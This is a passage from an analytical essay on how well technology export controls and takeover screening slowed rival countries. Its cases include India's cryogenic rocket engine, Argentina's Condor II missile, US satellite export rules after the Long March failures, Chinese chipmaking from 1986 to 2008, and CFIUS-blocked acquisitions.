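73.5 × 720 ≈ 52,900 kilonewton-seconds

That is 48 times the limit, so the sale clearly broke the guidelines.

The engine's usefulness for a missile is less clear. It was a cryogenic engine that burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, stored at about −253°C and −183°C. These propellants are very efficient, but The Wire Science points out that preparing such an engine takes days, while a missile has to be ready at short notice. Frontline accepts that nobody uses cryogenic engines in ballistic missiles. It attributes the restriction to fear that a buyer would learn how to combine rocket stages, a skill that long-range missiles also require.

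### India's cryogenic engine

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted to launch its own two-tonne communications satellites. The simplest way was to replace the top two stages of the PSLV, a smaller rocket it was still developing, with one cryogenic stage. In November 1990 the government approved this new rocket, the GSLV, with plans for an Indian engine and a first launch in 1995–96. Two months later, ISRO signed its contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, for two finished stages and the technology to make more.

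In November 1990, the United States changed its law to require sanctions for sales like this one. In May 1992 it banned trade and government contracts with ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years. Russia, which had inherited the contract, adopted export controls in line with the regime in January 1993 but didn't cancel the transfer.

Washington then offered Russia money, and the two governments negotiated a $400 million contract for space station work and permission for Russia to launch nine satellites commercially. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that in July 1993 Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, announced that India would get finished engines but no further technology or production facilities. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reported that Koptev told the Russian parliament that good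 relations with the United States were worth about $600 million and the Indian deal only $350 million. Frontline values the original contract at $128 million, which would have made the American offer even harder to refuse. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) argues that neither the regime nor the American law could have stopped the contract if the Soviet Union had survived. That is probably right, since sanctions alone had not been enough even against a much poorer Russia.

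Under the revised deal and an option that ISRO took up, India received seven finished stages and two mock-ups. In April 1994 it started a project to copy the Russian engine. ISRO's chairman had said this would take about four years, but The Hindu reports that his engineers were privately saying ten. The first Indian copy caught fire on the test stand in February 2000, less than 14 seconds into its first firing. The GSLV first flew in April 2001 with a Russian stage. An Indian engine flew in April 2010, but a fuel pump malfunctioned and the launch failed. The next flight with an Indian engine succeeded on 5 January 2014.

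### How much of the delay came from the denial

The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* says that India should have reached this point two decades earlier and names the denial of technology as a major reason. ISRO's own planning figures give a shorter delay. In the late 1980s it estimated that developing a cryogenic engine alone would take about 15 years and that importing the technology would cut this to six. Counting from the Soviet contract and from the start of the copying project gives:

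with the technology: 1991 + 6 = 1997

without it: 1994 + 15 = 2009

A reasonable guess is that the denial delayed India by five to ten years. The estimates above imply about 12, because the second date is very close to the actual first flight in 2010, but ISRO was using them to justify an import, and six years looks optimistic. The Russian engine had never flown. The stages arrived heavier than promised, and the first GSLV carried a 1.5-tonne satellite instead of 2.5 tonnes. Two of the first six flights with Russian stages failed because of those stages, and India's test site wasn't ready in time to test them. Soviet teachers would have helped with the manufacturing, but India still seems unlikely to have built its own engine before the early 2000s.

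The denial delayed the rocket itself much less, because Russia still supplied finished stages. After the new deal, according to Down To Earth's *Cosmic advances*, India planned the first launch for 1996–97, only a year later than the original date. The launch then slipped another four or five years, and late deliveries by Glavkosmos may explain some of that delay.

India also lost time through its own decisions. In the mid-1970s a French company offered its cryogenic engine technology for 10 million rupees, and ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on another engine. About a decade later France asked for a thousand times as much. ISRO's specialists recommended an Indian cryogenic engine in 1983, but the agency spent years deciding whether to build or buy. In 1994 the head of its cryogenics division, Nambi Narayanan, was arrested on false spying charges. The Space Review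 says the arrest badly hurt the programme.

The choice of engine probably mattered more. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) reports that ISRO abandoned its own design when it signed the Soviet contract. That design burned a little fuel separately to drive the pumps, which let engineers test each part before assembling the engine. The Russian engine fed the hot gas from its pumps back into the main chamber, which is more efficient but more complicated. ISRO kept copying the Russian design even after it lost its Russian instructors, then returned to the simpler type for its next rocket. An outright refusal in 1991 might therefore have delayed India less than a contract that fell through two years later.

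The American policy did little to prevent missile development, because the engine it delayed was poorly suited to missiles and the revised deal gave India seven chances to practise combining stages. It may have done more to protect established launch providers from Indian competition. Koptev told parliament that cancelling the transfer would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States, and India continued paying foreign companies to launch its larger satellites.

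### Why Argentina gave up the Condor II

Argentina, Egypt and Iraq started working together in 1984 or 1985 on a two-stage missile, which Argentina called the Condor II and Iraq called the Badr-2000. FAS's *Badr-2000* puts its planned range at about 1,000 km. Argentina couldn't build the missile alone and depended on European companies for technology and on Iraq for money.

Carlos Menem became Argentina's president in 1989. Despite protests from air force officers, he cancelled the contract with the Consen Group, which was managing the missile's development. In 1991 his government gave the project to a civilian space agency and announced that it was closing the factory. In 1993 it handed over most of the components for destruction.

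The Missile Technology Control Regime helped damage the programme. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, says it impeded the flow of expertise and cash. Such controls easily hurt a country that has to hire its missile engineers abroad. But NTI also names the collapse of the funding arrangement as a cause, and no one has identified a missing component that made the missile impossible to build. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that hard-line air force officers were still holding back key parts that year. They may have wanted the parts only as bargaining chips, but keeping them suggests that they thought the missile could still be built.

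The United States also offered Argentina computer and nuclear technology and sponsorship for membership of the regime. Denial probably made the Condor II slower and more expensive to develop, but the program seems to have ended because Argentina lacked money and President Menem preferred good relations with Washington. Menem wanted to get rid of the missile, while Indian governments kept paying for their engine for 20 years. The offers to Russia and Argentina also show that governments can use export controls in negotiations by offering access to a restricted technology or market.

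### The Long March failures and the 1999 law

The United States began letting China launch American satellites in 1988. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, each launch needed a presidential waiver. China's Long March rockets were cheap but unreliable. The American manufacturer Hughes lost satellites to explosions in 1992 and 1995. On 15 February 1996 a new model, the Long March 3B, carrying a satellite built by another American company, Loral, tipped over during take-off and hit a hillside after 22 seconds. China reported six deaths, but other accounts put the number at about 100.

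Insurers demanded an outside review of the Chinese investigation before they would cover more launches. Wah Lim, a Loral executive, led the review, with engineers from Hughes and several other companies. Chinese engineers had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance unit. The reviewers said this didn't explain the flight data, suggested two other places to look and recommended testing all three. The Chinese engineers ran the tests, dropped their first explanation and found the fault in one of the places the reviewers had suggested. A US House committee under Christopher Cox later investigated what the reviewers had told China, and its report is available on GovInfo.

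In May 1996 the reviewers faxed their findings to China without a licence. A Pentagon analyst learned of this from a trade newspaper. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million, though Loral maintained that its engineers had passed on no significant technology.

After the crash, China reported 28 successful launches in a row by October 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. If each launch had a one in ten chance of failing, a run that long would happen only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the rockets had probably become more reliable. Fixing the fault that the reviewers helped to find can't explain much of this, because at least one other Long March model used a different guidance unit. Their advice on quality control may have helped more. The main concern in a 1998 government review was that Chinese engineers had seen how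 Western engineers diagnose failures and could apply those methods to any rocket or missile. This was similar to the active teaching that the Bucy Report had described as much more valuable than products.

In 1998, before the Cox Committee had finished, Congress passed a law that from March 1999 put commercial satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. Some members of Congress blamed the leak on the Clinton administration's decision in 1996 to move satellites to the more lenient Commerce Department. But the State Department had issued Loral's two licences for the 1996 launch, and neither allowed an investigation of a failed rocket. Loral had broken the stricter department's rules, so tightening the rules did not address what had gone wrong.

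### What happened in China

The new law still applied to American parts after they were exported, so a European company couldn't send a satellite containing them to China. It also affected investment. Via Satellite (2007) reported that a plan to raise a Chinese company's stake in the satellite operator AsiaSat from 34% to 50% needed an ITAR review.

According to SpaceNews, American officials reasoned that slowing the Long March as a commercial launcher would also slow China's missiles. Commercial launches stopped for several years after 2000, but the Chinese government's own orders, for launching astronauts and communications, navigation and scientific satellites, kept the factories busy and paid for new models. By 2013, insuring a satellite on a Long March did not cost much more than on Europe's Ariane 5. The early Long March rockets were also derived from missiles China had already developed,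 so it is doubtful that a shortage of foreign customers could have slowed the missiles much.

China may have lost more in satellites. In the 1990s the president of the Chinese Academy of Space Technology admitted that its satellites were behind in navigation and stabilisation, and the academy hoped to sell satellites of world standard by 2000. It later sold its DFH-4 to Nigeria and Venezuela. The Space Review attributes these sales partly to the two countries' fear of American export rules. Without the law, China might have learned more from American suppliers, but it would have had less reason to develop the DFH-4. No one has published a convincing estimate of the delay.

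### Satellites without American parts

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without any parts covered by the American arms rules. The first flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line, and Chinese rockets had carried about half a dozen of its satellites and electronic payloads by 2013. Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, told Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that it had cut its purchases of American parts because the licensing delays were "unacceptable".

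At least some of the "ITAR-free" satellites contained controlled American parts, although the satellites had appeared to show that the American rules had created foreign competition. SpaceNews reported in August 2013 that Thales Alenia had dropped the label after consulting the State Department, which had been investigating it for years. The company said its American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000.

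The law had therefore been only partly effective for about a decade. But when the State Department enforced it more strictly, Thales Alenia couldn't easily do without American parts. Earlier in 2013 it had moved a satellite for Turkmenistan from a Chinese rocket to an American Falcon 9, because replacing the remaining American components would have required a long-term investment. The Defense and State Departments' *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) had called the munitions rules ineffective partly because equivalent satellites and technology were available from other countries. The Turkmen satellite suggests that equivalents were harder to find for some components than for whole satellites.

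### The cost to American companies

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) linked the law to a drop in American companies' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue, from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Companies surveyed for the report said they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 through 2006. The State Department had refused fewer than 1% of licence applications, and companies mostly blamed the long wait for a decision.

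Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the law explains much less of the fall in the American share than people thought. The share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the law was still in force. Demand had collapsed in the early 2000s after the dot-com bubble burst. Manufacturers also record their revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order, which means much of the 1996–98 revenue came from satellites ordered under the earlier arms rules.

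The Air Force study gives another reason for doubt, because the American share fell twice as far for all commercial communications satellites as for those in geostationary orbit, the high orbit over the equator that most traditional operators used. Iridium, an American company, had launched 88 satellites into lower orbits between 1997 and 1999, so the starting figure for all satellites was probably unusually high.

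The best evidence on the other side comes from new orders, which respond to a law much faster than revenue does. Mowry (2000) reported in *Common Ground* that American companies won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites in 1995–99 but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. Seven months is a short period in a market with so few orders, but the timing of the drop is consistent with an effect of the law. According to The Space Review, the operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, in 2003, mainly because of the export rules.

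The law probably did take some sales from American manufacturers, especially in its first few years, but it did not permanently push them out of the market. The largest estimate of lost sales, $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, comes from the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers (Space Daily, *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the losses companies themselves reported for 2003–06.

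In a defence bill for 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to reclassify satellites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) then brought most commercial satellites under the Commerce Department's rules. The ban on sending them to China remained, even for a foreign satellite with a single minor American part, so the companies that had wanted ITAR-free satellites for the Chinese market were no better off. The government's 2007 and 2014 studies concentrated on what the rules cost American industry, and Hoffner recommends that researchers study how much the rules slowed China.

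## Chinese chipmaking under loose controls, 1986–2008

The 1999 satellite law was meant to keep American parts off Chinese rockets altogether. Controls on chipmaking were milder. The United States sold China manufacturing equipment but held back the newest models, hoping to preserve a fixed lead. China's best chip factories were about five generations behind American ones in 1986 and about one generation behind by 2001. However, the United States had refused very few sales, and no other supplier country thought the sales were dangerous.

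### An unwritten rule

In March 2001 two senior officials, one from the Commerce Department and one from the Pentagon, told GAO that the government used export controls to keep Chinese chipmakers at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial production. This practice was unwritten. Under the published regulations, which did not mention generations, officials were to approve most exports to China unless an item would contribute directly and significantly to certain military activities, such as anti-submarine warfare or air superiority.

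In response to a draft of GAO's 2002 report, the Commerce, Defense and State Departments denied that the two-generation lead was policy. The State Department cited the lack of documents as evidence that no such policy existed. It also pointed out that the government had licensed advanced equipment for a factory in Tianjin owned by the American company Motorola. But that equipment made 0.25-micron chips, two generations behind the 0.13-micron state of the art. The Commerce Department weakened its denial by adding that it did limit "certain exports" to two generations behind, with exceptions for wholly owned subsidiaries of American companies. In January 2002, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, also described the two-generation lead as a policy objective and complained that the controls weren't achieving it.

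The denials may have been technically correct, since officials can follow a rule of thumb without adopting it as policy. They were also convenient, because a published target would have let anyone check whether the government was meeting it and would have been awkward to defend alongside a promise to approve most civilian sales. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, told Congress that the administration disagreed with those who wanted to treat China as the United States had treated the Soviet Union (USINFO, *Commerce Under Sec. Reinsch on China Export Controls*). At a later U.S.-China Commission hearing (*Export Controls and China*, 2002), Reinsch said that the American military now depended on electronics from civilian companies, which needed export profits to pay for research.

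### From five generations to one

The table gives GAO's figures for the smallest feature size in commercial production, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Year | China | United States | Generations behind | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 | 7–10 |
| 1994 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 10–13 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 5–7 |
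| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 3–4 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.5–2 |

Each new generation makes the features about 28% smaller, so the number of generations is the number of times the Chinese figure has to shrink by 28% to match the American one. In 1986 that took about five steps, and in 2001 it took one:

5 × 0.72⁵ ≈ 1

0.18 × 0.72 ≈ 0.13

If two generations take three to four years, each takes one and a half to two years. A lag of five generations is then roughly 7 to 10 years, and a lag of one generation is two years or less.

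The conversion from generations to years is rough. The American column covers just over six generations in 15 years, or about 2.4 years for each. At that pace, the lag would have been about 12 years in 1986 and a little over two in 2001, a larger drop than in GAO's headline figures. A lead of two generations would also have equaled nearly five years instead of three or four.

China fell further behind in chipmaking between 1986 and 1994, then advanced four generations in the next three years. No industry learns that fast by itself, so the jump must have come mostly from new production lines that foreign companies designed and equipped. The embargo may have been holding China back, since CoCom, which had covered China as well as the Soviet bloc, dissolved in 1994. But foreign investment in Chinese chip factories also took off from 1995, and the Chinese government had made chips a priority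 in its plan for 1991–1995. Because the controls weakened at the same time as money and foreign expertise arrived, it is very hard to separate their effects.

The last row of the table is also disputed. The Chinese figure of 0.18 microns came from SMIC, a Shanghai chipmaker founded in 2000 with international money. The Defense Department cited a November 2001 company press release showing that SMIC was only at 0.25 microns. That would put China two generations behind, the gap the unwritten rule was meant to preserve. GAO replied that SMIC's own managers had supplied its figure, but it also listed the factory's output as planned production. The Defense Department was probably right about what SMIC was making in 2001. If so, the United States kept its two-generation lead for longer than GAO's figure implies, but had still lost it by 2004. SMIC was by then making 0.13-micron chips, according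 to Tkacik (2006), in *Hearing on Chinese Military Modernization and Export Control Regimes*, and the American state of the art was about 0.09 microns.

### What feature size leaves out

Feature size shows how advanced a country's best chips are, but not what share of them work, which is called the yield. Engineers can tune a machine to print smaller features than its maker intended, but this lowers the yield, and a factory with a low yield may be unable to sell its best chips at a profit. The Defense Department added that tuning does little to increase the number of transistors that fit in a given area, and that a larger increase requires new equipment.

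A country's best factory can also be far ahead of its typical one. In 2001, 87% of Chinese demand was for chips with features of 0.6 microns or more, which were at least five generations old. GAO's 2008 follow-up report cites an industry estimate that 82% of China's chipmaking capacity in 2006 was still four to seven generations behind the state of the art, and that only about 7% was within one generation of it.

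Feature size also doesn't show who designed the chip, who made the equipment or who owned the factory. Ownership makes a large difference in 2001. GAO listed no Chinese owners for the three factories with the smallest features (SMIC, Motorola and a company called Grace). The most advanced factories with majority Chinese ownership were joint ventures with the Japanese company NEC, and their features measured 0.35 microns, which was three generations behind. By that measure, the United States still had more than the lead it wanted.

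### Foreign factories and willing suppliers

Of China's eight newest large chip factories in 2002, five were joint ventures with foreign companies such as Philips, Alcatel and NEC, and the other three were wholly foreign-funded. The Chinese government attracted the foreign investors with free land and low taxes. They brought training as well as equipment, the combination the Bucy Report had warned about. Export licences could restrict what a factory made with its machines but could do little to limit what its engineers learned from running them.

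The United States approved most licence applications to sell chipmaking equipment to China. From 1997 to 2000, according to GAO, officials approved 64.6% of applications for equipment and 78.3% of those for materials. They returned most of the others without a decision, often because the exporter had not answered their questions. Refusals made up less than 0.5% of the value of the equipment applications. As with CoCom, that figure understates the effect of the controls, but it is still very low for a policy meant to hold back an industry.

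Approved licences limited which chips a factory could make and which customers it could sell them to. But American officials in China had not checked any chipmaking equipment in five years. The Chinese government decided when inspections could happen, and most of those it allowed were of computers that no longer needed a licence. GAO blamed China's restrictions on access for a backlog of about 700 visits that had built up by 2002.

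Ownership could also change after the equipment arrived. Motorola got its licences partly because American officials trusted an American subsidiary. In 2003 it traded the Tianjin factory to SMIC for a 10% stake. Tkacik reports that analysts put the loss on the deal at about 90 cents on the dollar. The licences had controlled who first received the machines, but the deal passed them to a company that Washington had treated more cautiously.

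American refusals achieved little because other countries were willing to sell. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement all had chipmaking equipment on their control lists, but only the United States considered China's purchases a cause for concern. Members also had no rule against undercutting, so one could sell a buyer what another had just denied it. Of the 26 types of chipmaking equipment on the list, members agreed to report sales of only one.

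In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped the New Jersey company Emcore from selling a research institute in Hebei a machine that grows thin crystal layers for specialised chips, because it feared that the Chinese military would use it. A German company, Aixtron, then sold the institute an equivalent machine. In 2001 SMIC stopped waiting for an American licence for a machine from the California company ETEC and bought a Swedish one instead. The Commerce Department later allowed ETEC to sell SMIC a more advanced model.

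GAO's investigators saw a Beijing institute using two gases that the United States had refused to sell it. An institute official said the gases came from Europe and Japan. Nobody confirmed this, and the Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting the same chemicals, so they could also have come from the United States.

Since 1987, the Commerce Department had not finished a study of how easily China could get chipmaking equipment elsewhere. Companies had stopped asking for one because the last had taken years and was out of date when it appeared. Officials said they followed the market through industry briefings and trade news. They also thought a study was unlikely to lead them to lift the controls, since every producer was in a Wassenaar country. The Defense Department counted at most five producing countries, with the United States and Japan making most of the equipment.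 The equipment was therefore close to being a chokepoint, but the producing countries had not agreed to refuse sales to China.

### Licence-free sales to approved customers

By July 2008 SMIC was making 65-nanometer chips, while American companies were making 45-nanometer ones. China was still about one generation behind, as it had been for several years, although the Defense Department had predicted in 2002 that China might catch up by 2008.

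Meanwhile, American policy had moved further towards trusting particular customers. In June 2007 the Commerce Department introduced the validated end-user programme, which let approved companies in China receive certain controlled goods without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments examined each company's customers, ownership and record with American technology, and had to agree unanimously to admit it. The company promised to use the goods only for civilian purposes, keep records and accept inspections. Its approval lasted indefinitely unless the committee revoked it by majority vote.

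The department approved the first five companies in October 2007. Three of them could receive chipmaking equipment or materials: SMIC, the joint venture Hua Hong NEC, and the Chinese subsidiary of the American equipment maker Applied Materials. In theory, approved customers would get their machines sooner, and officials would have more time to investigate less familiar customers.

The programme ran into trouble over inspections in the same month, when China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies from hosting foreign inspectors without its permission and asked Washington not to approve any more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms. The Commerce Department wanted to rely on an inspection agreement from 2004, but that agreement required extra paperwork from the Chinese government, which the programme was supposed to avoid. GAO recommended suspending the programme until the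 governments reached a suitable agreement and the department had written procedures for the visits. The department refused, arguing that the 2004 agreement was good enough.

The programme can't explain much of China's progress in this period. By June 2008 only one of the three companies had used it to receive any equipment. Only about 6% of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China had gone through it since the first approvals, and the rest still went under licences. Officials had approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials between 2002 and 2007, and 62% of them required an inspection after delivery. The Commerce Department would not let GAO publish how many of those inspections took place.

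### Did the controls fail, or did nobody really try them?

*H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, lists this case among failed controls because the United States hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind and did not succeed. The controls did miss that target, but this doesn't show that they caused no delay. The State Department argued in 2002 that it was "almost axiomatic" that China would have got better equipment sooner without them. GAO declined to speculate about that, so it gave no estimate of the delay, but it concluded that the controls had not effectively slowed China's purchases.

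By 2001, the controls can't have delayed China's best factories by more than their whole lag, which was about two years on GAO's figures and three to five if the Defense Department was right about SMIC. Those factories ran on the same imported machines as their foreign competitors, so they would hardly have overtaken the rest of the world without the controls. The actual delay was probably much shorter, since buyers could usually turn to Europe or Japan. For 1994, when the lag was ten years or more, this method gives an upper limit too high to be very informative.

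Tkacik, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, drew the opposite lesson, that officials had not taken their own rule seriously. He wanted Congress to write the two-generation limit into law and move enforcement away from the Commerce Department, which he thought was too close to exporters. The low refusal rate and the missing inspections support his complaint. But one of his own examples shows why stricter American enforcement would not have been enough. In 2002 SMIC reportedly bought five machines for printing circuits on silicon from the Dutch company ASML, at a level the United States was refusing to license. The reported American limit was 0.35 microns, three generations behind the state of the art and so already stricter than the two-generation rule.

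Tkacik recognised the problem and thought Japan and Taiwan could be persuaded to cooperate and could help bring the Europeans along. Nobody tested that idea in this period. The case is therefore good evidence against one country controlling equipment that its allies sell freely, but it shows little about what a united group of suppliers could have done.

A rule tied to the state of the art also loosens as technology advances. Even with perfect enforcement, China could have bought each generation of equipment a few years late, and its factories would have advanced as fast as everyone else's. This delay might have preserved a commercial lead, but its military value is doubtful. The American F-22 fighter, then new, used a processor with 0.8-micron features, a size that Chinese factories had reached by 1997. China's defence industry had more trouble combining parts into reliable weapons, according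 to the specialists GAO consulted.

American officials disagreed about the military value of the factories, and sometimes seemed to contradict themselves. On 17 January 2002 Lisa Bronson of the Defense Department told the U.S.-China Commission that an advanced chip industry would support China's military modernisation. In comments Bronson signed the same day, the department complained that GAO's draft report contained no evidence of Chinese military capabilities improving in this way. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the future and the other the evidence so far, but they gave officials little basis for deciding how much of a lead was enough.

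### The machines still came from abroad

China learned to run advanced chip factories much faster than it learned to make the equipment for them. In 2006 its chipmakers spent about $1.6 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and $56 million on Chinese equipment, so imports made up nearly 97% of the total. Purchases of Chinese machines had more than doubled since 2003. More than 50 Chinese companies made some kind of chipmaking equipment, but only two made machines for advanced chips, and factories such as SMIC's were still testing those machines rather than using them for commercial production.

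The largest gap was in lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern on the silicon and largely determines how small the features can be. China had no domestic supplier of suitable machines. The United States had no leading supplier because a Dutch company had bought its last competitive manufacturer, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001. Japan and the Netherlands led in making these machines, so any serious attempt to restrict them would need both countries' help.

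Chinese factories also imported much of their know-how. SMIC acquired production methods for memory chips from the German company Infineon in 2006, and in December 2007 it licensed IBM's 45-nanometer process, which it did not expect to use commercially until 2009. A narrow gap in feature size was therefore mainly evidence that foreign suppliers were still willing to sell. If they had stopped, SMIC could have kept using its existing machines for a while but would have struggled to keep up with the next generation.

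Some American analysts saw this dependence as a benefit of the policy. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, argued that selling older technology had kept rivals reliant on American suppliers while the United States stayed ahead. But it is doubtful that open sales kept China dependent. The United States never controlled equipment for making silicon solar cells, which is similar to chipmaking equipment but simpler, and China came to dominate making this equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from another think tank, attributes the different results mainly to the much greater complexity of chipmaking machines. If so, neither the controls nor the willingness to sell explains much of China's weakness in chipmaking equipment.

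China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment lasted well beyond 2008. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes American equipment as essential to nearly every Chinese chip factory in October 2022. Washington introduced controls that month which, according to the China Leadership Monitor, were meant to leave China further behind than its usual one or two generations.

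## Blocked and permitted company takeovers, 1987–2018

SMIC bought its machines one at a time and licensed its processes from several foreign companies. A takeover can bring in machines and processes all at once, and inbound screening is the main way to block one. Governments usually review takeovers to protect something at home, such as a supplier the armed forces rely on, and they rarely say whether they also hope to slow the buyer down. The buyer's actions after a decision are better evidence of its effect than the official reasons.

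### From Fairchild to the 2018 law

President Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order in 1975. For its first 13 years it could study foreign investments but had no power to stop them.

In October 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu offered about $200 million for 80% of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneering California chipmaker that was losing money. The secretaries of commerce and defence both objected, and Fujitsu gave up in March 1987. Fairchild supplied fast chips to American supercomputer makers, which competed with Fujitsu, so officials worried about American customers depending on a rival. The objection can't have been to foreign ownership alone, because Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company. Probably no one expected blocking the deal to slow Fujitsu much. Japanese companies already led in memory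 chips, and Fujitsu kept making its own chips and supercomputers.

Congress responded in 1988 with the Exon–Florio amendment, which lets the president suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover of an American company. Before acting, the president must find credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security, and must also find that other laws, such as export controls, don't give enough protection.

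Companies usually notify CFIUS of a deal themselves. The Treasury chairs the committee, whose members include the Departments of Defense, Commerce, State and Energy. The intelligence agencies assess the buyer. Under the current rules, the committee has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide. The committee can clear a deal on conditions, such as the sale of a sensitive division. Most companies withdraw when they learn that the committee will recommend against the deal, so presidents rarely act. Presidents issued only five orders against takeovers in the three decades to 2018, four of them against Chinese buyers.

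The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended CFIUS's reviews from controlling stakes to minority investments in companies with critical technology, if the investor gets a board seat or access to nonpublic technical information. It also made some notifications compulsory. An early draft would have covered technology that American companies put into joint ventures abroad, but Congress left that to export controls after companies objected.

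### MAMCO and the machine tools

President Bush issued the first order in February 1990, against the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), a state trading company. CATIC had bought MAMCO, a Seattle company that machined metal parts for aircraft, the previous November. GAO's *The President's Decision to Order a Chinese Company's Divestiture* (1990) notes that the deal closed before CFIUS had finished its review, so the president had to make CATIC sell. The Los Angeles Times' *China Must Sell U.S. Aircraft Parts Maker, Bush Says* (1990) reports that CATIC had until 1 May to find an acceptable buyer.

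The White House spokesman, Fitzwater (1990), said the decision rested on "credible confidential information", so its exact grounds are secret. Many companies can machine aircraft parts, so losing MAMCO would have done the United States little harm. The aim was presumably to stop CATIC from using MAMCO to learn or buy things it couldn't get from within China, so this was plausibly an attempt to slow the buyer's technological progress.

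If so, the effect didn't last long. In September 1994 the Commerce Department licensed the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas to sell machine tools to CATIC, supposedly for building civilian airliners. By April 1995 six of them had turned up at a factory in Nanchang known to make parts for military aircraft and cruise missiles, according to the US House select committee that also investigated the Long March failures. The department waited six months to open an investigation and turned down its field office's request to suspend exports to CATIC.

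The order may have denied CATIC machines and also experienced machinists, whom the later sale didn't supply. But it's hard to see how the order could have delayed CATIC by more than about five years, and it may not have caused any delay, because nobody knows what CATIC would have moved from Seattle to China.

### Aixtron and Lattice

Aixtron was a German company, so in 2016 the US government had little of its own to protect. Its machines grow very thin crystal layers for LEDs and for the chips in radars and satellites. Aixtron had supplied the Hebei research institute in 1998 after Washington stopped an American competitor. Grand Chip Investment, a German company with Chinese owners, offered about €670 million for it. On 2 December 2016 President Obama prohibited the purchase of Aixtron's American business, which employed about 20% of its staff, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes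 law firms' notes. According to LexBlog, the president had no power over the German parent, but the deal couldn't easily go ahead without the American business.

The US Treasury said the risk lay in the military uses of Aixtron's whole body of technical knowledge. Slowing the buyer's country was most clearly an aim in this case, out of all the blocked deals. Aixtron kept selling machines to Chinese customers, so the order withheld only the know-how to build them. This made little difference in the LED business. The Shanghai company AMEC already had a competing machine when the bid failed, and by 2018 it was the leading supplier of machines for making blue LEDs. The order may have mattered more for military chips, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

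On 13 September 2017, President Trump blocked the $1.3 billion purchase of Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon maker of programmable chips. The buyer was Canyon Bridge, an investment fund with Chinese state money. The White House cited both the possible transfer of Lattice's designs to the buyer and the US government's own use of Lattice chips, so the order had both defensive and offensive reasons.

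Nine days later Canyon Bridge agreed to buy Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors, for £550 million. Imagination sold its American processor business separately, which kept CFIUS out of the deal, and the British government didn't intervene. The fund had quickly found another chip designer to buy, but graphics designs are no substitute for programmable chips, so China didn't get what Lattice would have given it. It is also unclear what the purchase added, since Chinese companies could already license Imagination's designs without owning the firm.

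Some orders to undo a takeover come too late to keep much from the buyer. If the buyer has run a plant for more than a year, its engineers will remember how the plant worked even after it hands back the equipment. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, an American company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up chipmaking assets it had bought in 2024 from Emcore, whose 1998 sale to Hebei the Commerce Department had stopped. Mondaq describes such orders as rare.

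### Magnets and robots

In 1995 General Motors sold Magnequench, an Indiana company that made powerful magnets from the rare-earth metal neodymium, for about $70 million. The buyers were an American investor and two companies linked to the Chinese state. CFIUS cleared the sale. Carmakers and electronics companies bought most of the magnets, but guided bombs use them too. The new owners opened a plant in Tianjin around 2000, and by 2004 they had closed the factories in Indiana and moved the work to China.

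China now makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets. The sale of Magnequench can explain only part of this, although people often cite it as the cause. Chinese factories were already making another kind of neodymium magnet in 1995, and the country had plenty of ore and low wages. The sale brought China patents, customers and a process for making magnet powder, all of which would have taken years to build up. Blocking it might have delayed that part of the industry by several years. It probably would have done more to keep production in Indiana, which would have been a good, though purely defensive, reason to block it.

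The Chinese appliance maker Midea bought the German robot maker KUKA in 2016 in a deal that valued KUKA at about €4.5 billion. German ministers would have preferred a European buyer but didn't find one, and German law at the time gave them little ground to object. CFIUS cleared the deal after KUKA agreed to sell its American aerospace business, a condition that protected American aircraft programmes but did not slow Midea.

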